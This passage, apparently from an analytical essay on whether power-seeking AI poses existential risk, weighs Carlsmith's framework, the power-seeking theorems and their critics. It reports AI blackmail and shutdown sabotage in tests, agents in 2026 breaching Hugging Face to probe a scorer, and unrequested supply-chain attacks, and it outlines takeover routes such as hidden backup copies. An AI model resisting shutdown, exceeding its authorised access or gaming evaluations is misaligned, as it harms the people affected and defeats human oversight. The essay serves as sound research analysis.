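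Most models fell short of that standard. Every one of them took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a poor pair of towers. GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when following instructions, but did no better than the others when it also had to choose the arrangement. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models' ranking on goal-directedness stayed roughly the same across tasks and didn't closely follow their abilities, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property separate from skill.

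This is evidence against a very tight link between capability and agency, at least in models from early 2025. Developers have since released much stronger models, and Everitt and colleagues had to leave out the reasoning models of the time because those models kept inventing the environment's responses. The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model whose training rewarded short answers might stop measuring early because it was pursuing brevity, so a low score doesn't mean a system has no goals.

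Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found evidence of stronger coupling between capability and goal-directed agency. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. They repeated questions with the options in the opposite order and tested how well a utility function, which gives each outcome a single value, could predict the choices. Its predictions were more accurate for larger models. The largest models' preferences also rarely formed cycles, an inconsistency in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Cycles occurred in less than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

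Larger models also more consistently valued intermediate situations by the outcomes they were likely to lead to. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in a meaningful sense, which is a strong conclusion to draw from evidence that consists mostly of stated preferences. An agent could act on a consistent ranking of outcomes, but a model can have one without doing anything to bring those outcomes about.

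Hägele and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They asked models the same questions at least 30 times and divided the errors into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance

The study defines incoherence as variance divided by error. A model that always picks the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors are entirely random scores 1. The study tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions, general knowledge questions and software problems. In all these settings, incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or increased with size, although that trend was noisy.

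Hägele and colleagues also trained models of different sizes to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models came closer to the target overall, but bias shrank faster with size than variance did. The models appeared to learn the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

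The definition makes this result easy to misread. If a model's squared bias falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and its variance from 0.20 to 0.15, its incoherence rises from 40% to 75%, even though its behaviour has become less erratic. The blogger RobertM complains in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the paper switches between this technical meaning of incoherence and the ordinary one. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't determine the conclusion. One problem, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, is that models reason for longer on harder questions. They partly addressed this by comparing long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were much less coherent and about equally accurate, so the difficulty of the questions can't be the whole explanation.

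A more serious limit is that all the main tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives matched what people wanted. They say that if the objective is wrong, bias could come to dominate as models improve. Worries about misaligned agents mostly concern that case. Their method also describes only failures. An agent that completes 95% of its long tasks must be pursuing its goals steadily most of the time, even if the other 5% of its runs fail randomly.

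These three findings can all be true of one model, which could have stable preferences between outcomes, make less effort than it is capable of, and fail unpredictably when a problem is too hard. Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked for a single letter, A or B, which leaves little room for errors to build up. Hägele and colleagues also found that larger models were more coherent on easy questions. The results diverge on long, difficult tasks. Organisations can also become less coherent as they become more capable. A commenter on RobertM's post agreed that Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is far more capable.

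### What the spread of agents settles

By late 2026, AI companies widely sell agents that write software, search for information and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. This shows that people do build goal-directed systems once they can, and they are working hard to make them more persistent. The same discussion includes the remark that theoretical arguments about coherence are moot, because the industry now explicitly wants intelligence that amounts to long-term coherence. Anyone who gave a low probability to people building agents of any kind should have raised it. Carlsmith's premise 2 is a stronger claim, because it concerns only APS systems.

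The spread of agents does not show that capability requires agency, just as the near-universal use of petrol engines for most of the twentieth century did not show that cars need them. Companies built agents because customers like to hand over a whole job, which is an example of Carlsmith's first route. Many agents consist of a language model that can answer questions by itself, plus instructions, tools and software that returns the result of each action to the model. Much of the capability of these agents existed before anyone assembled them. Later training for long tasks makes capability and agency harder to separate, because it improves a model's skill and persistence at the same time.

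A better test would give the same model the same tasks in two forms. In one it would act on its own, and in the other it would only advise people or fill in steps of a fixed procedure. If the second version fell further behind as tasks got longer, however much time and money it had, that would support Soares. If it stayed competitive with somewhat more time or money, that would support Drexler.

Whether long and difficult tasks require agency matters even to someone who is sure that people will go on building agents, because it determines what society would lose by lowering P(B|A). If agency is mainly a convenience, governments could restrict the most autonomous systems and society would still get most of the scientific and economic benefits, though more slowly and with more human work. If those tasks do require agency, the same restriction would mean giving them up.

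## From agency to a disposition to seek power

The main reason to expect agents to seek power is instrumental convergence. An AI system whose job is to fetch coffee can't do it if someone switches it off, so staying on helps. Staying on would help just as much if its job were to make paperclips or prove theorems. Money, computing power and information would also help with these jobs. We can therefore guess some of an agent's instrumental goals (what it wants because it helps with something else) without knowing its final goals (what it wants for its own sake). Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who gave the idea its best-known statement in 2012, concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such means.

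That conclusion goes further than the steps before it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that a billion dollars would help him with many of his aims, but he is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because it would take time he values more than the money and he might fail. Thorstad would likewise find more money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help many agents reach their goals ("Goal Realization"), that many agents would actually pursue it ("Goal Pursuit"), and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded ("Catastrophic Goal Pursuit"). The coffee example supports only Goal Realization. Even Goal Realization may need further argument, since Sharadin, in *Promotionalism,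 Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that convergence arguments require an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

### What an agent needs before it seeks power

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) sets out three groups of conditions that must hold for an AI system to rationally try to take over the world. Carlsmith chose this extreme case for simplicity, and thinks the same conditions apply to smaller acts, such as resisting shutdown.

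The agential prerequisites are that the system can plan, that its behaviour in the case at hand comes from planning, that it sticks to a plan for long enough to carry it out, and that it considers plans that involve taking over. The language model that continues a business plan may be able to plan, but its behaviour may not come from planning. A system may also never consider takeover, just as someone who goes out for coffee doesn't think about conquering the world to make sure of getting it. Carlsmith contrasts this person, who would reject the idea at once if it came up, with a sociopath who would happily rob his elderly neighbour but has never thought of it. Developers might be able to stop takeover at this stage if they learn to filter the plans that a system considers.

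The goal-content prerequisites are that the system has a goal of causing some outcome in the world, and that this goal extends far enough into the future for a takeover to succeed and help achieve it. A takeover that needs a month is no use to a system that has to deliver coffee within five minutes. Carlsmith considers the second prerequisite a weak point in the classic arguments for AI risk. Companies will want systems that can, say, make money over the next year, but it doesn't follow that those systems will have goals for the whole future of the universe.

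The last group is incentives. The agent must prefer its best takeover plan to the best thing it could do without one. A simple way to write the comparison is:

p × S + (1 − p) × F > B

Here p is the agent's estimate of its chance of success, S is how much it values a successful takeover, F is how much it values a failed one, and B is how much it values the best harmless alternative. S has to account for anything the agent would dislike doing to take over. Carlsmith treats such dislikes separately, as "inhibitions", because a strong aversion to lying or killing could rule out an otherwise attractive plan.

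He gives an example of an agent that has the planning ability and the goals but not the incentive. It wants only to spend the next week with its family and to make a single paperclip. Taking over the world would let it check and recheck that the paperclip exists, but it would have to leave its family for a month to hack and build. Suppose it values the week at 100 and the paperclip at 1, and can be 99% sure of the paperclip if it stays at home. Staying at home is then worth 100.99 and taking over is worth 1, so it stays at home even if it is certain that it would win.

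The table compares this agent with two others, using made-up values. It assumes that a failed takeover leaves the agent with nothing.

| What the agent cares about | Best alternative (B) | Takeover succeeds (S) | Takeover fails (F) | Chance of success it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its family and one paperclip | 100.99 | 1 | 0 | No chance is high enough |
| One paperclip | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | More than 99% |
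| As many paperclips as possible | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | More than 1% |

The agent in the middle row comes from Bostrom, who imagined an AI system taking over the world to be sure it had made at least one paperclip. Carlsmith points out that this makes sense only if takeover has almost no downside. Even a 1% chance of losing the paperclip would make the plan unappealing. The agent in the bottom row may be no better at planning, but it would attempt takeover even if it were very unlikely to succeed.

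He concludes that the classic arguments rely heavily on the premise that some AI systems will be able to take over very easily and in many different ways. If success is nearly certain, the agent can ignore the cost of failure. If there are many routes, it can probably find one that doesn't trigger its inhibitions. In a footnote, he says his 2021 report was "somewhat guilty" of neglecting these trade-offs. Without that premise, the same agent might leave power alone when it has a 5% chance of success and try to take it when it has a 95% chance. So C depends partly on how hard people have made D.

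A key disagreement in the comments on the post is how much an AI system would value the alternative to a takeover. One commenter argues that AI systems could grow rich lawfully by selling their labour, which would spare them the losses and danger of a fight. He adds that even an easy takeover may not be worth it if compromise gets the system most of what it wants. Another expects the value of the alternative to be close to zero, because the systems' values would hardly overlap with ours. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that a state can seek power without obliterating all its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about the people in other states. Modest concern for humans could also be enough to keep an AI system from destroying humanity, if doing so would gain it little that it couldn't get otherwise.

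### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to replace the informal argument with a proof. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) use the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning. An agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that gets the agent as much reward as possible. The researchers keep the environment fixed and ask which actions are optimal as the rewards vary.

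Suppose a system can either shut down for good or stay on and then settle permanently in room a or room b. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these three final states in six different orders. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so staying on is best in the other four. With nine rooms instead of two, staying on would be best in nine-tenths of the orders.

The general proof works by swapping rewards. If an assignment makes shutdown best, exchanging the rewards for shutdown and room a makes staying on best. Every assignment that favours shutdown therefore has its own partner that favours staying on, so the assignments that favour shutdown can't be in the majority. Turner and colleagues say that a claim holds for "most" reward functions when, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements support the claim as contradict it.

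They also define power, as an average over possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward an agent can collect starting from state s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, a permanent shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

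Their main theorem covers agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. Roughly, when an environment has separate sets of places to end up, and one set contains a copy of the other, most reward functions make it optimal to end up in the larger one. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Avoiding death is therefore optimal under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring system.

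Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems apply only to optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, and that real systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments. A theorem in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the result to policies that are close to optimal. Turner and colleagues also note that designers try to choose good rewards, so a random rearrangement of rewards may be a poor guide to what they will choose. They conjecture that optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but say that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others.

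### Is power-seeking the default?

Gallow and Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, both use decision theory to test the idea. They imagine a rational agent with randomly chosen desires and ask whether we can still predict what it will do. The random choice represents Bostrom's claim that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal.

Gallow finds that such an agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and give it more choices later. Suppose that an agent can either keep its present desires and later choose between *a* and *b*, or change its desires in a way that will make it choose *a*. The three possible outcomes are *a* with its present desires, *b* with its present desires, and *a* with altered desires. Each is equally likely to be its favourite, and keeping its desires lets it choose between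 the first two, so keeping them is best two times in three. This result covers only simple cases. Helena Ward and Jen Semler's *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the broader claim that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals.

An agent can be biased towards having more choices without being biased towards survival. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so an agent with random desires will probably play. An action can also be unlikely despite a bias towards it. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. Gallow doesn't find a general bias towards staying alive or acquiring resources, and he thinks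 the biases he does find give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea. He defines power as the range of probabilities that an agent can give to different outcomes. If one option lets the agent do everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to take it. If it extends the agent's range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to take it, and will accept some risk to get it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a living agent can usually bring about whatever would have happened if it had died, by doing nothing.

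But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any single outcome to 25%, with the rest equally likely. Which option gives the agent more useful power depends on what it wants. An agent that dislikes only one outcome should choose the first option, which guarantees that it avoids that outcome, whereas the second gives it only a 92% chance of doing so. An agent that likes only one outcome should choose the second, which gives it a 25% chance of getting that outcome rather than 11%.

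Gallow and Tarsney disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Gallow allows for agents that care about how they reach an outcome. A system that values calculating the digits of π might not want to interrupt its work to seize more computers, however much they would speed it up later. For such an agent, two routes never lead to exactly the same result, so one option can't include everything another offers. Tarsney accepts that an agent might dislike seeking power, but says that if people know nothing about its preferences, they have no reason to think dislike more likely than attraction. Both results depend on that ignorance, and neither philosopher argues that the AI systems people build will have random goals.

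Tarsney thinks that convergence is a better guide to what agents will do when they have a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Such power would tempt most agents unless they were already satisfied or had to give up a great deal to get it. He thinks convergence may be little help in predicting what agents will do in a world like today's, where even the most powerful can't hope for anything like absolute power. He also notes that one agent can have power without others having less. If several friends are ordering a pizza and would all go along with whatever anyone suggested, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

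### Whether the theorems apply to trained systems

Thorstad makes three objections to using the theorems as evidence of existential risk. One is that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown, whereas the argument requires that agents pursue enough power to disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues define power as being in a good position to achieve one's goals, which even an agent that wanted to save the whales would want.

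His next objection uses a made-up environment called Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that replaces the single shutdown state. There the agent does things like count sheep, and it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. The same problem arises in the three-state example if shutdown is split into ten numbered off states while rooms a and b stay the same. An off state then gets the highest reward in ten-twelfths of the orders. Perhaps agents would go to Dreamland, in which case developers have an easy way to make them safe. More plausibly, a sensible agent would regard all the off states as much the same. But then the number of states has little to do with what the agent will do, which is a serious problem for a proof that works by counting them.

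The last objection is that rearranging an agent's rewards reveals little about the agent itself. Thorstad uses himself as an example. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her, so most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime. But he isn't just lucky to have his values, because his upbringing didn't pick them at random, and training doesn't pick an AI system's goals at random either. Carlsmith repeats Garfinkel's point that most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but that this is no reason to expect a particular car not to work.

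Later theorems were intended to describe real training more closely. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the results to many kinds of decision-making that are far from optimal, as long as changing the target changes the behaviour in the right way. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar considered only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. They proved, under some simplifying assumptions, that the agent would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. This partly answers Thorstad, because training can leave an agent's goals undetermined in situations it has never encountered. But the answer still depends on which of the remaining goals training tends to produce, and that is an empirical question.

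Thorstad expects language models to do fairly well here. Many standard examples of faulty goals come from simple systems with crude rewards, such as one that was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomato plants and learned to put a bucket over its head. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent would do hours into a difficult task, when breaking a rule would help it finish.

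He also argues against a stronger claim than link C, namely that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek catastrophic amounts of power. C requires only that some of them seek power in unintended ways. If one company in ten trained such an agent, C would be true even though power-seeking wasn't the default. But defending C this way requires evidence about what training produces, which theorems about most possible goals can't provide.

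### What tests and incidents show

In a 2023 review, Rose Hadshar found strong empirical evidence that AI systems exploit flaws in the goals people give them. She found no public example of a misaligned system seeking power, and described the overall evidence as concerning but inconclusive.

By 2025, researchers had examples of models resisting replacement or shutdown in artificial tests. Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to the email of fictional companies. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other options, and it knew of no such case in real use. In another test, the research group Palisade gave OpenAI's o3 maths problems and warned it partway through that the computer would soon shut down. In some runs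 o3 sabotaged the shutdown script, even when it had been told to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment and found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task.

That result suggests that the models were trying to finish the problems and had no separate goal of surviving. This is compatible with instrumental convergence, which predicts that an agent will resist shutdown to finish its work. But the tendency seems to have been shallow, since one clear instruction removed it.

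In 2026, agents from AI laboratories reached real systems outside their tests. In the largest known case, in July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its August 2026 report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026.

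These cases are stronger evidence than the 2025 tests because the targets were real. The Hugging Face agents gained access to resources in ways their designers did not intend, which fits a literal reading of C. But if METR is right about the motive, they sought that access for the sake of the evaluation, so "overreach in a task" is the better description. The incident shows that agents will cross a serious boundary to do better on a task, and that many of them can do it together. It is much weaker evidence that they would seek lasting control once the task was finished. The misconfigured evaluations are harder to interpret, because an agent instructed to attack a simulated target may not detect that it has reached a real one.

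The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared two OpenAI models in a full simulation. According to The Next Web's September 2026 report, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside the scope of its task, in 29.2% of runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they rely on. OpenAI's cybersecurity filters were off for Astra, so its figure does not describe what customers would see.

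It is tempting to conclude that more capable models are more disposed to seek power. But the percentage of completed attacks depends on two things:

completed attacks = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

If both models attempted the attack in 40% of runs, Astra would have succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%, and they would differ only in capability. If both instead succeeded in 80% of their attempts, Astra would have tried in about 37% of runs and Sol in about 8%, and they would differ only in how often they chose to attack. The completion rates fit either explanation, or a mixture. Even if the researchers counted every failed attempt, a comparison of two models couldn't establish a trend, because models differ in their training as well as their capability. A third, more capable model with different training might attack less often than either.

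A more informative experiment would count attempts across many models and vary whether the agent needed the extra access to complete its task. It would also let the agent continue after finishing the task. If the agent broke in only when it was stuck, and left the access unused afterwards, it would be overreaching. If the agent gathered access it didn't need, or tried to keep access for later, that would be much better evidence of a power-seeking disposition.

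## From power-seeking to irreversible power

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 gained access that nobody had given them, and Hugging Face contained them within days. Link D requires a far larger and permanent failure, in which AI systems take power from nearly everyone and people never get it back. Carlsmith puts the probability of that outcome at 40%, given that power-seeking AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. Soares thinks this is far too low. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy in 2021, thinks that people would very probably stop such systems. They disagree about what obstacles a capable system would face and whether people would learn from smaller failures.

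### What "permanent" and "almost all of humanity" add

AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage, about 1% of what the world produces in a year, by disrupting financial markets for a few weeks, and have no influence left at the end. Damage on that scale therefore doesn't imply disempowerment, which depends on who can decide what happens afterwards.

"Almost all of humanity" excludes cases in which some people stay in charge. If a government used obedient AI systems to rule everyone else, most people would lose power but the rulers would keep it, so premise 5 would be false. But the premise doesn't require a single AI ruler. Carlsmith points out that no one person or institution runs the world, yet chimpanzees are powerless relative to humans. Many competing AI systems could leave humans powerless in the same way.

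"Permanent" therefore means that humans never regain power, even if one AI system later overthrows another. Extinction is the only case in which permanence needs no further argument. Carlsmith gives two examples of how people could otherwise lose the means of recovery. A system might have so many backup copies that people could destroy them all only by shutting down the internet or wrecking every existing computer. Or it might control weapons so powerful that continued fighting would be extremely destructive. People could still act in both cases, but the loss of power might last because nobody was willing to accept the terrible damage that reversing it would cause. That damage would probably grow with delay if the systems also ran most of science and industry.

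### Whether thinking alone could be enough

Bostrom calls a lead large enough to let one actor dominate the world a "decisive strategic advantage". In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argues that the main obstacle to such an advantage is very probably the quality of thinking. His example is a system that designs tiny machines, lets them spread unnoticed into everyone's bloodstream, and then kills everyone at once. Cells already contain ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions, so he thinks a mind that understood protein folding well enough would have the tools it needed. With an internet connection, it could get money anonymously and hire people to do the physical steps.

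Soares also expects abilities to arrive in jumps. Someone who has worked out 90% of how a nanomachine would behave can't build one with 90% of the effect. Soares says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours of work by six-year-olds. If AI progress is like this, few failures will be worse than minor but less than total. Soares thinks there is only a narrow range of ability in which a system could do a trillion dollars of damage but couldn't kill everyone, and that developers might pass through it in a weekend. On this view, nearly all systems able to make a serious attempt are also able to succeed, which leaves little of link D to estimate separately.

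In his replies, Carlsmith objected that most technologies improve gradually. The first powered aeroplanes, in 1903, flew only hundreds of feet, and the first Atlantic crossing came much later. Similarly, a system that could almost build nanotechnology might already do impressive things with it. He found the comparison with six-year-olds more persuasive, since a much larger model might think much better than its predecessor. But he noticed how much the story relied on nanotechnology, biotechnology and almost unlimited hacking. Without them, he found it harder to describe how one system would suddenly take over through persuasion, economic output or conventional weapons.

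So a lot depends on how far a system could get without experiments. If a working design takes many failed attempts, the system needs laboratories, materials and time, and people have chances to notice. Soares considers the case for an advantage based on thinking "pretty open-and-shut", but his protein example shows only that such machines are physically possible, not how much trial and error it would take to get from understanding proteins to building a weapon that works the first time.

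The speed of AI progress also matters, but people often combine several claims about it. Carlsmith separates fast progress from discontinuous progress, which is much faster than past trends predict, and from concentrated progress, which leaves one group or system far ahead. AI might also speed up AI research until progress became explosive, with or without a single system that repeatedly improved itself. Some of these could happen without the others. Progress could be very fast, for example, but follow an established trend and be spread evenly among many companies. Carlsmith thinks the risk is serious even if none of these claims is true.

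Fast progress would still make correction harder, because people would have less time to learn from failures and a lead of a given length would bring a larger advantage. If some useful measure of ability doubles every year, a developer six months ahead is about 40% ahead on that measure. If it doubles every month, the same developer is ahead by a factor of 64.

### Rivals, hardware and access

Aschenbrenner sees society as a collection of dangerous agents that keep each other in check. China has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, and Amazon has enormous economic power, but neither has taken over the world. A misaligned AI system would likewise face many opponents, including people with specialised AI systems for cyber defence. It would also need computers, and governments could intercept chip shipments at sea or destroy data centres with missiles.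 Aschenbrenner concludes that the danger depends on one system suddenly leaping ahead, or on many systems deceiving people for years in a highly correlated way.

Carlsmith replied that competition between AI systems protects humans only if humans can still compete. He imagines very powerful systems that each try to maximise clicks on a different website. They might hold each other in check indefinitely while human institutions have no influence over any of them. People could avoid this by building aligned systems as capable as the misaligned ones. Without aligned systems, they would have to rely on advantages such as simpler AI tools, control of chips and existing armies. Carlsmith calls relying on these advantages "a temporary fix if it works at all", at least while the most advanced systems keep improving.

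The two men also disagree about whether many systems would fail together. Aschenbrenner finds it implausible that American and Chinese military systems, built to fight each other, would collaborate against humans. Carlsmith thinks the systems could fail together without collaborating, because if nobody knows how to align them, every country that builds them will build misaligned ones. But he takes comfort in the possibility that misaligned systems might want very different things, and in the complicated bargaining he expects between them and humans, at least while the systems are not yet extremely powerful.

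On hardware, Carlsmith answers that training a system takes far more computing power than running it, so a system could be dangerous with a small share of the world's chips. It could buy or steal access to them, or persuade people to provide it, and officials might not be confident enough of the danger to order a bombing. Aschenbrenner is right that people can seize computers, but they have to know which ones the system is using. Copies on thousands of rented machines would be harder to find than a system running in its developer's data centre.

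Other physical obstacles apply to nearly every route to power. Carlsmith observes that a system that outperforms the best individual workers doesn't necessarily outperform the best organisations with the best technology. Factories and laboratories are hard to hide, and a modern chip factory costs billions of dollars. But these obstacles could shrink. A system can take over an automated factory more easily than a factory that needs human workers, and much more of the world's infrastructure may be automated by the time anyone builds APS systems.

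*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) puts even more weight on society's control. It compares AI with electricity and the internet, which it considers normal technologies even though they transformed the world. In passages that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes on his blog, Narayanan and Kapoor split intelligence into capability and power. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and more and more human work to consist of directing AI. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* recommends resilience, which means institutions that can adapt to harms they can't predict. A critic writing in *AI is not normal technology* thinks they are deeply wrong to treat AI as a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs, but that some of their policies may be right anyway.

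People decide how much access to give AI systems, but it is less clear whether they would refuse access when refusing put them at a disadvantage. Carlsmith imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees much cleverer than humans. The chimps work for food and entertainment, and they can design vaccines, win elections and plan military campaigns. Some people would use them despite knowing the risk, and anyone who refused would lose elections and fall behind competitors. The chimps could gain a lot of power this way without breaking into anything.

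### Whether the stronger side would settle

The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. His reasons for expecting capable, misaligned systems that seek power are much like Carlsmith's, but his last step is simpler. He claims that a system capable of disempowering humanity will succeed if it tries. This holds only if "capable" means able to overcome whatever opposition exists at the time, since a system that could defeat the defences of 2026 might fail against those of 2090.

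One critic disputed Dung's prediction by citing the standard economic theory of war, in which rational opponents usually do better by settling, even if they care nothing for each other, because war destroys things that both sides want. Suppose an AI faction and humanity are dividing resources worth 100, and a war would destroy 20. If both sides know that the AI would win with 90% probability, it can expect 72 from fighting and humans can expect 8. Any peaceful division that gives the AI between 72 and 92 is better for both than war.

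This argument can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. If the AI puts its chances at 99% and humans put theirs at 50%, the AI will want at least 79 and humans at least 40, which together exceed what there is to divide. Such a disagreement is easy to imagine, because nobody has experience of a war between humans and AI systems. Dung's critic accepts that human irrationality could start a war, but points out that humans are already irrational and that most of them are not at war at any given time.

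The other problem is that the agreement might not last, so it could prevent a war and humans could still lose their power later. An AI faction that grew stronger could break the agreement, and humans might have no way to tell in advance whether it would. Carlsmith has a similar doubt about sharing power with systems that people can no longer correct. Even if people reached a compromise with such a system or confined it to a limited domain, a system with long-term goals that had already taken power would have reasons to take more, and it would have opportunities to do so as long as it remained.

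### Warning shots and the chance to learn

Carlsmith calls early, correctable cases of misaligned power-seeking "warning shots". Garfinkel has argued that if AI progress is gradual and the problem is real, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic and have time to work on solutions. Carlsmith agrees that weaker systems are easier to stop and worse at judging when they will get caught. Serious incidents could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. Nuclear accidents, for example, helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, perhaps too much.

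But he thinks relying on warning shots is too optimistic. Developers may train away the behaviour they can see without changing the objective behind it. Better systems will also predict more accurately which attempts people would detect, so incidents could become rarer while the underlying problem stayed the same. There might not be a long period of clumsy attempts, because a system that understands why power is useful is close to understanding why it should avoid getting caught. Some systems might behave well for years after deployment, until other failures had weakened society enough to improve their odds of gaining power.

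Even when people recognise a danger, they may not act on it. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and governments began to discuss it at a high level in the late 1960s, but the problem is still getting worse. Soares describes Covid-19 as a 10-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and predicts that it won't end gain-of-function research, in which scientists give pathogens new abilities in order to study them. Only a handful of academics favour that research, whereas AI has huge businesses behind it.

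Carlsmith found this fairly compelling, but he expects a frightening enough AI disaster to change politics. If an AI crashed the financial system and released a biological weapon that killed 50 million people, and governments regained control only by turning off the whole internet, he can imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb each other's large computing clusters. Soares agrees that this might be enough, but doesn't expect an AI to be capable of that much and no more. Aschenbrenner thinks society is already too cautious about new technology. Regulators halted a Covid-19 vaccine over extremely rare side effects, and in 2020 no country deliberately infected volunteers to test vaccines faster, although the first to do so could have gained a huge advantage.

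These precedents differ in how easily people could do without the technology. Countries that gave up nuclear power had other ways to generate electricity. Giving up advanced AI would be much harder if hospitals, armies and most companies depended on it, so a warning in the 2020s might produce a stronger reaction than an equally clear one decades later.

Carlsmith and Soares disagree less than they first appear to. When Aschenbrenner suggested that a scary failure might lead to a moratorium, Carlsmith answered that the failure would have to be terrifying enough to unite the world but too weak to succeed, which "might be a narrow band". He also told Soares that he was considering changing premise 5, because a world with a trillion dollars of damage might be closer to full disempowerment than he had assumed.

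### The response to the incidents of 2026

80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* applies Carlsmith's term to the 2026 incidents, which provide a small test of correction. Five days after Hugging Face made the attack on it public, OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible. Scientific American reported that Hugging Face had used its own AI to detect and investigate the intrusion, which fits Aschenbrenner's prediction that defenders would have AI of their own. But according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Hugging Face had to use Chinese models because the US government had made American companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities. That rule was meant to keep those abilities from attackers.

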